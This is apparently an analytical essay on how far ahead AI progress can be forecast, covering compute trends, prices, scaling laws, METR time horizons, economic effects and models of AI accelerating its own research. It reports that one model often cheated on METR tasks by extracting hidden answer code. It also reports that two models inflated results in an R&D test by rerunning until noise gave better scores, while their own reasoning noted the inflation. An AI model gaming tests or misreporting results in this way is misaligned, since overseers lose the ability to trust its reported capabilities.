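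With so many outcomes moving together, more questions add little. If the errors on n questions all have a correlation of ρ with one another, their average is only as reliable as that of this many independent errors:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between questions were 0.3, a value chosen here for illustration, Prieto's 69 questions would provide as much information as 3.2 independent ones. A thousand questions from the same period would provide only as much as 3.3, so only forecasts from other periods could add much more.

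Saturation, when models approach a benchmark's maximum score, makes the problem worse. Todd forecast FrontierMath scores of 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030. If models score between 94% and 100% in 2030, the 2030 forecast will be off by at most three points, while the 2026 forecast was off by at least 62. A plot of these errors against lead time would make longer-range forecasts look more accurate. But the 2030 forecast was further off in timing, because models passed 32% at least a year earlier than Todd expected and came close to 97% more than three years early.

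Task time horizons have no upper limit, but METR's tasks can only measure them up to a point. Only 19 of its software tasks would take a person more than 8 hours, and Opus 4.6 could solve 14 of them at least some of the time. The top of METR's range for that model's time horizon is 12 times the bottom. If horizons double every four months, a 12-fold range spans more than a year of progress, which is longer than many of the lead times under study. Cotra doubted that METR could create enough new tasks to measure horizons through the end of 2026.

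Ten-year forecasts that can be checked are the scarcest, because the deep-learning era has so far covered only one full ten-year period. Accuracy on short-range forecasts cannot substitute for them. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100, so it did little to show whose long-range estimates to trust.

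The next group of tournament questions resolves in 2030, about eight years after the forecasts were made. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

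## Which AI quantities stay forecastable, and which do not?

Forecasts of AI's inputs, such as computing power, rest on longer and steadier trends than forecasts of what AI will be able to do. Forecasts of when AI will first achieve a particular feat have been the least accurate. For most quantities, the only evidence is a past trend and one or two extrapolations whose target dates have passed. The lead times given here are therefore the longest for which there is any evidence, and the true predictability horizons could be longer or shorter.

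### Computing power and spending

The computing power used to train the most notable AI models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Few other measures of AI have such a long trend. For leading language models, Epoch AI estimates growth of about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% range of fourfold to sixfold.

Even so, a trend this steep becomes hard to extrapolate within a few years. If a forecaster assumes fivefold annual growth and the true rate is fourfold, the forecast will be twice the true value after 3.1 years. After five years, projections from the two ends of Epoch AI's range differ by a factor of 7.6, though at fivefold annual growth that is only about 15 months of progress.

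Computing power is easier to forecast a year or two ahead because companies are already building much of the supply. A large data centre needs land, permits, a power supply and chips before it can open, and projects of that size are hard to hide, so forecasters get advance notice. One of the largest, at New Carlisle in Indiana, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips and cost about $35 billion. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

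The largest recent change of trend happened despite long construction times. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 set off a rush for Nvidia's H100. Since 2024 it has grown only about 2.5-fold a year, according to Josh You in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. A forecast made at the end of 2023 by extrapolating that year's rate would have been too high by a factor of two within ten months and by a factor of 5.8 after two years. The sixfold growth it predicted for the first year took about two years. Growth may have slowed further since, but the apparent slowdown is not statistically significant and could reflect a lull between generations of chips.

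The total stock of chips is easier to forecast than quarterly sales, because one unusual quarter changes it only a little. Emberson estimated in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. A later estimate in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the most recent year's growth at 2.6-fold, so extrapolating the earlier rate would have overestimated capacity by a factor of only about 1.3. But capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold over the same year, because newer chips improved more at that work than their raw speed suggests. An accurate forecast of raw computing power may therefore not be enough to forecast how much work the chips can do.

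Spending is also growing steeply, but it can't keep growing this fast for long. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and was spending at an annual rate of nearly $40 billion by the third quarter of 2026. Its spending grew about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Three more years of fourfold growth would take it to about $2.5 trillion a year, roughly 8% of the current US economy.

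The trend does not show when growth will slow, but company accounts offer some clues. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page reported that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, further growth depends on reserves, lenders and investors, and it could end within months if the lenders and investors lose confidence.

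Revenue forecasts have missed by moderate amounts. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, projected that the largest AI company would have annualised revenue of $38 billion in September 2026. Anthropic's was around $65 billion, as Todd points out, so the projection was too low by a factor of 1.7, 17 months ahead. If revenue grows fivefold a year, roughly the industry's rate in 2025, that error amounts to about four months of growth.

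### The price of a given score

Roodman and Bye (2026) found in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. They tracked the cheapest way to reach fixed scores on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games. Their main data begin in 2023, though rougher evidence suggests the trend goes back to late 2021.

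Rates of decline vary widely around that average. In early 2025, a model from OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could match that score for 0.04 cents a question. The price fell 725-fold, whereas a 13-fold yearly decline would have produced a 47-fold fall. Prices fell 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics but only 7- to 10-fold for game-based puzzles.

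The price of a given level of performance also falls more slowly as that level ages, by 66% a quarter at first but by only 32% a quarter two years later. Extrapolating the first rate for two years gives a 5,600-fold fall. If the rate instead declines steadily from 66% to 32%, the price falls about 350-fold, so the extrapolation overstates the fall by a factor of 16. A forecaster can avoid this mistake by using the price history of older scores, the approach that worked for solar panels and transistors.

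Different definitions of price cause larger disagreements. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that the expected cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.2-fold a year on another. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models. Zhu followed the same models over time, as statistical agencies do for software, and found that prices fell by about 10% a year. Adjusted for the improving quality of the models on sale, prices roughly halved each year. The cost per completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, increased the amount of text used per task faster than the price of text fell.

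Projections from Zhu's quality-adjusted rate and the 13-fold rate differ by a factor of two in less than five months. Both rates can be correct because the first describes posted prices across the market and the second describes the cheapest way to reach a score. But a company that uses the 13-fold rate to budget for AI could be badly wrong if its own cost per finished task is flat.

Adjusting prices for quality adds uncertainty. When Zhu removed benchmarks whose questions might have leaked into training data, the ranking of models hardly changed, but the yearly rate of price change shifted by a factor of 1.6. Prices may also partly reflect subsidies. One reader of Roodman and Bye's article pointed out that investors are covering AI companies' losses, so prices could rise without any change in the technology. All of these figures describe past prices, and none comes from testing a forecast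 made in advance.

### Training loss

One of the most regular relationships in AI is between computing power and training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that loss fell smoothly as models, datasets and computing power grew, with some of the trends covering a more than ten-million-fold range. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and fitted the equation

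L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of adjustable values in the model and D is the amount of training text. E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became, and A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the data. With the fitted values α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, making the model ten times larger reduces the error from limited size to 46% of its original value, and training on ten times as much text reduces the error from limited data to 52%. Doing both takes about 100 times as much computation.

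The early results described the general pattern well but were a poor guide to how developers should use it. Kaplan and colleagues advised spending most additional computing power on larger models. Hoffmann and colleagues found that developers should increase the amount of training text as fast as model size, and that many of the largest models of the time had been trained on far too little.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI accurately predicted the model's final loss shortly after training began, using smaller models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the computing power. At fivefold growth a year, computing power would take 5.7 years to increase that much. But the forecast looked ahead only the length of the training run, and the small models used the same methods as the large one. Like a climate projection, it was conditional on its inputs, which OpenAI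 already knew. Forecasting the loss of the best model in 2032 would also require forecasting computing power, data and new methods.

Even a perfect forecast of loss would leave performance on a particular task uncertain. Suppose a task has 50 steps and any mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes 8% of attempts. At 98% it completes 36%, and at 99.5% it completes 78%. Small, steady gains in accuracy per step produce a sudden jump in the completion rate, and the timing of the jump depends on the number of steps.

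Loss is also an average over all kinds of text, so a rare but valuable skill may barely affect it. OpenAI managed to predict GPT-4's success on a set of programming problems but noted that some abilities remained hard to predict. On one test where larger models had done worse, GPT-4 reversed the trend. More recently, developers have improved models' abilities through additional training after this first stage, and equations for the first stage's loss do not cover those improvements.

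### Combined measures of ability

Individual benchmarks saturate too quickly to support long trends, so researchers combine them. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimated model ability and benchmark difficulty on a common scale, which allows comparison of models that never took the same tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses this method. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the index in November 2026, five points above the previous best, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The score was above the existing trend for reasoning models, but one model is weak evidence of a new trend.

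Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) comes closest to a proper hindcast of these trends. The researchers fitted eight types of curve to early data on four measures of ability, used each curve to predict results up to 12 months ahead, and repeated this with progressively more data. Separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions for three of the four measures: the capabilities index, METR's task time horizon and a combined mathematics index. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

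A forecaster in early 2024 could not have used this method, because companies had not yet released any reasoning models. The best-performing curve therefore depends on knowing about a structural break that people recognised only afterward. Several other accelerating curves also predicted well, including one that bends gently upward and one that reaches infinity on a particular date, so the test could not establish a precise growth rate. Curves that are hard to tell apart over 12 months can give very different forecasts for 2031.

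The acceleration may not apply to AI in general. The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and developers can easily train models on the results. A single straight line best fitted the results on the fourth measure, WeirdML, which gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. However, only about a year of the WeirdML data came from before reasoning models.

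### The task time horizon

METR's measure is in units of time, which are easier to understand. Skilled professionals attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long they take. It then fits a curve showing how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

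In 2025 METR reported that the longest time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but about every four months since 2024. It warned that the faster rate was hard to distinguish from noise and could be a one-time gain from training models to act as agents. The table extrapolates both rates.

| Quantity | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
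| Growth over 18 months | 5.9-fold | 23-fold | A factor of about 4 |
| Growth over five years | 380-fold | 33,000-fold | A factor of about 86 |
| Time until a thousandfold rise | 70 months | 40 months | 30 months |

An error of a factor of 86 does not prove that nobody can forecast five years ahead, because the same two forecasters disagree by only two and a half years about when a thousandfold rise will happen. Whether that is accurate enough depends on the decision. It might be enough for planning a university course, but not for choosing when to hire.

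The AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* (2025) converted the two rates into dates. At the slower rate, AI would be able to complete month-long tasks in 2030, and at the faster rate, in 2027. The slower rate also implied that AI would be able to complete day-long tasks with 80% reliability in 2028.

Later measurements fit the faster rate better. The table extends both rates from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. METR estimated its time horizon at about an hour for 50% success and 15 minutes for 80%.

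| Later measurement | Months later | Forecast at 7 months | Forecast at 4 months | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, 50% success | 12 | 3.3 hours | 8 hours | 12 hours (range 5.3 to 66) |
| Mythos preview, 80% success | 14 | 1 hour | 2.8 hours | 3.1 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 50% success | 16 | 4.9 hours | 16 hours | 11.3 hours (range 5 to 40) |

Forecasts based on the slower rate were too low by factors of 2.3 to 3.7, while those based on the faster rate stayed within a factor of 1.5. The slower rate would have put the Mythos preview's result in about March 2027, 11 months too late. Extrapolation therefore worked at lead times of up to 16 months, but only for people who trusted about a year of noisy data over a six-year trend. Favoring recent data in the same way in 2023 would have produced a bad forecast of chip sales.

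The trend also depends on which tasks METR includes. In January, METR (2026) expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228 and doubled the number that would take a person eight hours or more. Its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. Extrapolating the two rates for five years gives forecasts that differ by a factor of 14, even though most of the tasks and models were the same. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and used estimates for the rest.

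ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested how much these human times matter. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The time horizons were less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At one doubling every four months, that equals about five months of progress. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, a possible bias that remains untested.

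A steady trend in time horizons may not mean steady progress in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Leading models passed through the easier range between 2023 and early 2025, so extrapolating from that period could have overestimated later growth, although growth did stay fast.

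These measurements are now near the limit of what METR's tasks can show, so it may soon be impossible to score forecasts of time horizons. In May 2026 METR began warning that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. The next month, METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, which often cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. Its time horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. That gap equals about 18 months of growth at the faster rate. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were warning in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' abilities were becoming harder to measure.

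### When will AI first do something?

In December 2024, AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, surveyed 1,580 researchers who had published at leading AI venues (*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*). According to Todd, their median estimate was that AI would first solve a major unsolved mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, in about 2054, roughly 30 years later. In September 2026, less than two years after the survey, OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize Problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

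Other forecasters also missed it. Todd gave it a 7% chance of happening by December 2027, for a Brier score of 0.86. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to predict the breakthrough. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

Mathematical ability did follow a trend, but Todd underestimated it when he forecast FrontierMath scores. He also overestimated the gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having the new ideas needed for an open problem. To forecast when AI will cross a threshold, a forecaster has to know both how fast ability is growing and how much ability the threshold requires, and the second is often more uncertain.

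One AI Futures Project forecaster estimated the time horizon an AI would need to match human programmers, giving an 80% range from 16 to 4,000 hours. Those figures are eight doublings apart, so even if the forecaster knew the growth rate exactly, the arrival date would still be uncertain by 2.7 years with a four-month doubling time, or 4.6 years with a seven-month one. Another forecaster's range for the required time horizon extended to 1,200 years, because he doubted that success on METR's tasks would carry over to real work.

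Estimates of the requirement can also change abruptly. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain that in April 2026 Kokotajlo reduced the 80% time horizon he thought necessary for fully automated programming from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At his estimated doubling time of four months, this change alone moved the expected date about six months earlier.

Forecasters also get no feedback on a threshold until AI crosses it. Someone who is wrong about a growth rate usually finds out within a year. The number of Millennium Prize Problems solved by AI was zero every year until 2026, so a forecast of no change was correct every year until then. In the earlier example of the 50-step task, a model can improve a great deal while still failing nearly every attempt.

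People may also think of one particular problem when the question allows for several. Six Millennium Prize Problems were still unsolved in 2024. If AI had an independent 5% chance of solving each one in a given year, its chance of solving at least one that year would be 26%.

Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that extrapolation works best for tasks AI can already partly do and badly for tasks it can't do at all. In 2013 the Oxford researchers Carl Frey and Michael Osborne assumed that computers could do only what a programmer could specify in rules, and deep learning soon proved them wrong. A table of what AI could do, published in 2016 by the AI researcher Andrew Ng, left out answering questions, generating images, programming and mathematics, which were all among AI's best-known abilities by 2025.

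For tasks that AI cannot yet do, Erdil suggests reasoning from the human brain. He estimates that matching a brain's learning up to age 30 takes about 10^24 operations. AI developers had already exceeded that, so they lack a good enough learning method rather than computing power. He assumes that finding one will take between 10^30 and 10^45 operations of research, with every tenfold range equally likely. If cumulative computing grows a thousandfold by 2030, it will cover 3 of those 15 tenfold steps, which gives a 20% chance of human-level AI by then. He halves this to 10% to allow for errors in the model, but adds that the real chance should be significantly higher.

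This method doesn't require future AI to resemble today's, but its answer depends heavily on a limit that nobody has measured. If the upper end were 10^35 instead of 10^45, the same calculation would give 60% before any adjustment. The futurist Ray Kurzweil used similar reasoning in 1999 to predict that human-level AI would arrive in 2029. In 2012 Hanson extrapolated from experts' estimates of past progress and concluded that it would take at least a century. The two forecasts conflict, and it is too early to tell whether either is right.

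The overall pace at which AI reaches a group of milestones is easier to predict than when it will reach any single one. The 2016 survey of AI researchers, for example, got the overall pace about right for 32 milestones over six years. Now that AI regularly solves open mathematical problems, forecasters can treat the number solved as a trend and predict next year's total.

### Effects on society

Forecasters who expected AI to have little effect on the economy have so far been right. Todd wrote in 2025 that most of the economy would "probably continue pretty much as normal for a while", and neither GDP nor employment has changed greatly because of AI. However, these forecasts match the no-change baseline, so they show no skill. To show skill, a forecaster would have to predict when the effects will appear or how large they will be.

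GDP figures are also too noisy to reveal a modest effect quickly. Suppose yearly growth typically differs from its average by 1.5 percentage points and the years are independent. If AI added half a point a year, the increase would take about 36 years to reach twice its standard error. An increase of three points would take only one year. The absence of a visible boom is therefore evidence against forecasts of explosive growth in 2026, but it is little evidence for or against forecasts of a moderate boost.

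The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise output by about 0.7% over ten years. As Erdil explains, the estimate started from a finding that AI could affect about 20% of tasks, measured by their share of wages. Acemoglu then assumed that automation would be worthwhile for 23% of those tasks and would cut their total cost by about 15%. Multiplying the three figures gives about 0.7%.

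All three figures describe AI as it was around 2024. If AI could do half of all tasks and automation were worthwhile for 80% of them, the same calculation would give 6%. Acemoglu's figure is a reasonable estimate if AI improves only at tasks it could already do, but a poor ten-year forecast if AI learns to do new kinds of work. The forecast period ends in 2034, and even then GDP data alone could not confirm an effect of 0.07 percentage points a year.

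GDP has a much longer record than any other quantity in AI forecasting. In Lunsford and West's tests, the best ranges for variables such as growth in GDP per person were well calibrated up to 25 years ahead. The forecasts began in about 1918, so they covered much of the spread of electricity and the arrival of computers. A planner can use ranges like these for 2050 as long as AI affects growth no more than those technologies did. If AI affects growth more, we can't tell from this record how reliable the ranges will be.

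Adoption changes much faster. The share of Americans who use AI nearly every day has more than doubled, according to Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. In mathematics, 4% of new preprints acknowledged using AI in April 2026 and 25% did in August. A forecast from these two points depends almost entirely on the scale used to extrapolate. Adding another 21 percentage points over the next four months gives 46% by December, while multiplying the ratio of preprints that acknowledge AI to those that don't by eight again gives 73%. Acknowledgements can also rise because authors become more willing to admit using AI.

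Widespread use of AI does not immediately produce the effects people expect. In polls in June and September 2026, Epoch AI found no detectable increase in the share of US adults experiencing cyber incidents since the launch of Claude Fable 5. But three months is a short time, and a poll of the public could miss attacks on companies.

Forecasts for science will be easier to check. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which extrapolates the growth of computing power, predicts that the digital parts of research will advance proportionally more than the physical parts. By 2030, researchers could test this by comparing how long each stage of a project takes.

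Laws stay unchanged for long periods and then change suddenly. Most bills never pass, so a forecast that a bill will fail is usually correct but shows little skill. Once a law has passed, forecasters can use its timetable to predict when its rules will take effect. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, set starting dates for its rules up to three years ahead. But legislators can change such dates, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems.

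### The quantities compared

The last column gives the longest lead time at which anyone could check a forecast or extrapolation, accurate or not, against the outcome.

| Quantity | Recent trend | How forecasts or extrapolations fared | Longest lead time with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power sold each quarter | 2.5-fold a year since 2024 | The 2023 rate was too high by a factor of 5.8 | 2 years |
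| Total computing power | 2.6-fold in the latest year | An earlier rate was too high by a factor of 1.3 | 1 year |
| Revenue of the largest AI company | Growing several-fold a year | *AI 2027* was too low by a factor of 1.7 | 17 months |
| Price of a given score | Down 13-fold a year | Untested, and the rate depends on the definition | None |
| Training loss | Falls smoothly as computing power grows | OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 was accurate | One training run using known methods |
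| Capability indices | Two to three times faster with reasoning models | A single trend missed the acceleration | 1 year |
| Task time horizon | Doubling every 3 to 4 months since 2024 | The four-month rate was within a factor of 1.5; the seven-month rate was too low by up to 3.7 | 16 months |
| A single mathematical breakthrough | No trend before the event | The median estimate was 2054; OpenAI announced a solution in 2026 | 21 months |
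| A group of 32 AI milestones | Mixed | The overall pace was about right | 6 years |
| Share of work that AI assists | Rising | Most forecasters expected 4%; it was 5.7% | Less than 1 year |
| AI's effect on GDP and jobs | No large effect yet | "Little change" was right, but matched the baseline | About 18 months |
| Average growth in GDP per person | Returns to a long-run average | The best ranges were well calibrated | 25 years, if AI causes no larger break than past technologies |
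| New AI laws | Rare, sudden changes | No scored record | None |

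## What happens to forecasts if AI speeds up its own development?

Extrapolating a trend assumes that the process behind it stays roughly the same. That may not hold for AI research, because AI can do a growing share of it. If better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, the growth rate keeps rising and past rates become a worse and worse guide. Vinge expected this kind of feedback when he predicted a wall across the future. The feedback is the strongest argument that AI progress has a real predictability limit, because better data and clearer questions might not remove that limit.

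### A model of the feedback

Let A be the level of AI ability, starting at 1, and let t be the time in years. A simple model of the feedback is

dA/dt = A^(1+β)

The proportional growth rate is A^β, so β sets the strength of the feedback. If β is zero, the rate never changes and A grows 2.7-fold every year. If β is positive, each gain in ability raises the growth rate. If β is negative, each gain makes the next one harder, which economists call diminishing returns. For any β other than zero, the solution is

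A = (1 − βt)^(−1/β)

If β is positive, A becomes infinite after 1/β years. This is impossible, so the model must fail shortly before then, but that date, called the take-off date below, is a useful marker for when growth would become extremely fast. The last column of the table shows how long a forecast stays within a factor of two if the forecaster underestimates β by 0.1.

| β | A after 6 months | A after 1 year | A after 1.9 years | Take-off | Forecast too low by a factor of two after |
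|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 3.8 | Never | 36 years |
| −0.25 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 4.7 | Never | 9.7 years |
| 0 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 6.7 | Never | 4.2 years |
| 0.25 | 1.7 | 3.2 | 13 | 4 years | 2.4 years |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 400 | 2 years | 1.6 years |

After six months, the highest and lowest values of A differ by only 14%. Strong feedback (β = 0.5) produces 1.5 times as much growth as no feedback after one year, and 60 times as much after 1.9 years.

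In practice the forecaster must also estimate the initial growth rate, which makes the curves even harder to tell apart. A constant growth rate chosen to fit the first year stays within 2% of the curve for β = 0.25 and 6% of the curve for β = 0.5. Measurements of AI ability are rarely that precise, as the wide ranges around METR's time horizons show. But by 1.9 years, the constant rate fitted to the β = 0.5 curve gives a value of 13, while the curve itself reaches 400.

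Diminishing returns make forecasting easier. With β = −0.5, the same mistake about β takes 36 years to throw the forecast off by a factor of two, because growth keeps slowing. Someone who expects AI research to get steadily harder therefore has less reason than most to dismiss long-range forecasts.

### Has progress sped up?

METR looked for signs of this feedback at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks there from August to October 2026, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. Scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified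 tasks, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times.

METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up, but thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025.

The estimate depends on the method. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models reduced the figure to 1.4. Outsiders also cannot check much of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

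A single jump in ability could also look like acceleration, but it would leave the later growth rate unchanged, while feedback would keep raising it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks someone who saw only Anthropic's public models could argue that ability jumped once, with the Mythos model, and otherwise kept growing at the old rate. He thinks the scores of unreleased models rule this out.

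In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

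The following month, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) describes this as AI helping scientists to design, train and debug its successors. Under this broad definition, both statements could be true, since AI can help researchers a great deal without yet raising the overall rate of progress. Kavukcuoglu also credited it with a faster release schedule, but a company can release models more often without improving them any faster.

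*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether AI can invent a training method by itself. Epoch gave 3,000 GPU-hours each to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 and asked them to match the gains from a method that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but only 15% after accounting for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's method did not help.

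Both models also exaggerated their results by repeating almost identical training runs until random variation produced a better score. Their own reasoning included the observation that this would inflate the result. Newer models whose training data probably included the human method still did not fully match it, so implementing an idea was difficult, as well as coming up with one.

The test covered only one invention, and its result does not contradict METR's finding. Anthropic's researchers could be working much faster with AI that writes code and runs experiments, even if that AI cannot yet complete a research project alone. Owen and Bye also point out that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

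### From a faster pace to a date

In the model, the growth rate is inversely proportional to the time left before take-off, so it doubles whenever the remaining time halves. If feedback alone doubled the rate over the past year, take-off is one year away, whatever the value of β. Cotra (2026) similarly writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

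The table applies the model to METR's estimates. It compares average growth from March 2024 to October 2025 with average growth over the following twelve months, counting each point on the index as the same proportional gain in A.

| Estimated speed-up | Where the figure comes from | Take-off date if feedback explains all of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Lowest of the alternative analyses | Early 2039 |
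| 1.4 | Models from all developers | Mid-2029 |
| 1.5 | Bottom of the 95% interval | Late 2028 |
| 1.9 | Main estimate | Autumn 2027 |
| 2.8 | Top of the 95% interval | Early 2027 |

Within the 95% interval, the dates differ by less than two years, but the choice of analysis can move the date by over a decade. The date also depends on the cause of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues calculate that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Using 1.7 instead of 1.9 moves the date from autumn 2027 to early 2028.

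None of these are serious predictions, because they assume that the same feedback has operated since early 2024 and will continue. If the speed-up happened only once, for example because developers found a better way to train models, the growth rate could stay at its new level without ever leading to take-off.

### Limits from computing power and experiments

Whether the feedback continues depends partly on what research needs besides researchers. Cotra separates progress into growth in training compute and better methods, which let developers get more from the same compute. Automating AI research mainly speeds up the improvement in methods. If better methods used to provide half of all progress, they must improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. If they provided two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast.

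Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes for simplicity that labour and experiments matter equally, so that research speed grows with the square root of labour. Allowing for uncertainty in METR's estimate, she assumes that methods are improving two to three times as fast, which requires the equivalent of four to nine times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner. She therefore guesses that AI is now making Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive, close to the twelvefold increase that the company's staff have informally reported.

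A shortage of computing power could still stop the acceleration later. In Cotra's version, research goes √L times as fast with L times as much labour. In an alternative version, computing power limits the speed-up to a factor of four, and research goes 1/(0.25 + 0.75/L) times as fast.

| Increase in effective labour | Research speed in Cotra's version | Research speed with a ceiling of four |
|---|---|---|
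| 10-fold | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| 100-fold | 10 | 3.9 |
| 1,000-fold | 32 | 4.0 |

The two versions are almost identical at the labour increase Cotra estimates for today, so today's pace cannot show which is right. Davidson (2026) makes the same point without the figures in *Updates from METR report*. He argues that METR's result rules out the view, held by some economists, that more research labour achieves little without more computing power. But the result does not rule out a shortage of computing power soon afterwards, which he had always considered more plausible.

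Davidson breaks the feedback into three links. Better AI provides more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. METR's report made him much more confident in the first link, but only slightly more confident in the other two. One reason for doubt is that some new methods might work only in larger training runs, so developers could not discover them without more computing power. He concludes that whether progress keeps accelerating "could go either way". Even if it does not, he expects progress to become two to three times as fast once AI does all the research.

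Human work could be another bottleneck. If AI completed 80% of research instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, research would go five times as fast. Better AI could speed it up further only by taking over some of the remaining 20%. Epoch AI's test suggests that inventing new methods is still part of the work left to people. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding.

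### The dispute over the superexponential curve

In 2025, forecasters were already arguing about how to model acceleration. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), which provided the calculations behind the *AI 2027* scenario, predicted the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task as well as a leading company's best engineer, but much faster and more cheaply. One of its methods extrapolated METR's task time horizon, starting from 15 minutes at 80% success in March 2025, with a doubling time of 4.5 months.

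Before counting any speed-up from AI doing research, Lifland gave a 45% chance that the doubling time would stay constant, a 45% chance that growth would be superexponential, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before, and a 10% chance that the trend would slow. In support of superexponential growth, Lifland argued that an AI able to do month-long tasks has already learned most of what it needs for two-month tasks, whereas going from one day to two may require new skills. Lifland also cited the faster growth in METR's data since 2024.

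The superexponential curve is the model above with β at about 0.15. The doublings take 4.5 months, then 4.05, then 3.6, and so on, so infinitely many of them take only 45 months in total. The table shows when each curve reaches different time horizons, assuming 2,000 working hours a year. Lifland's median estimate of the time horizon needed for a superhuman coder was 10 years, and the top of his 80% range was 1,200 years.

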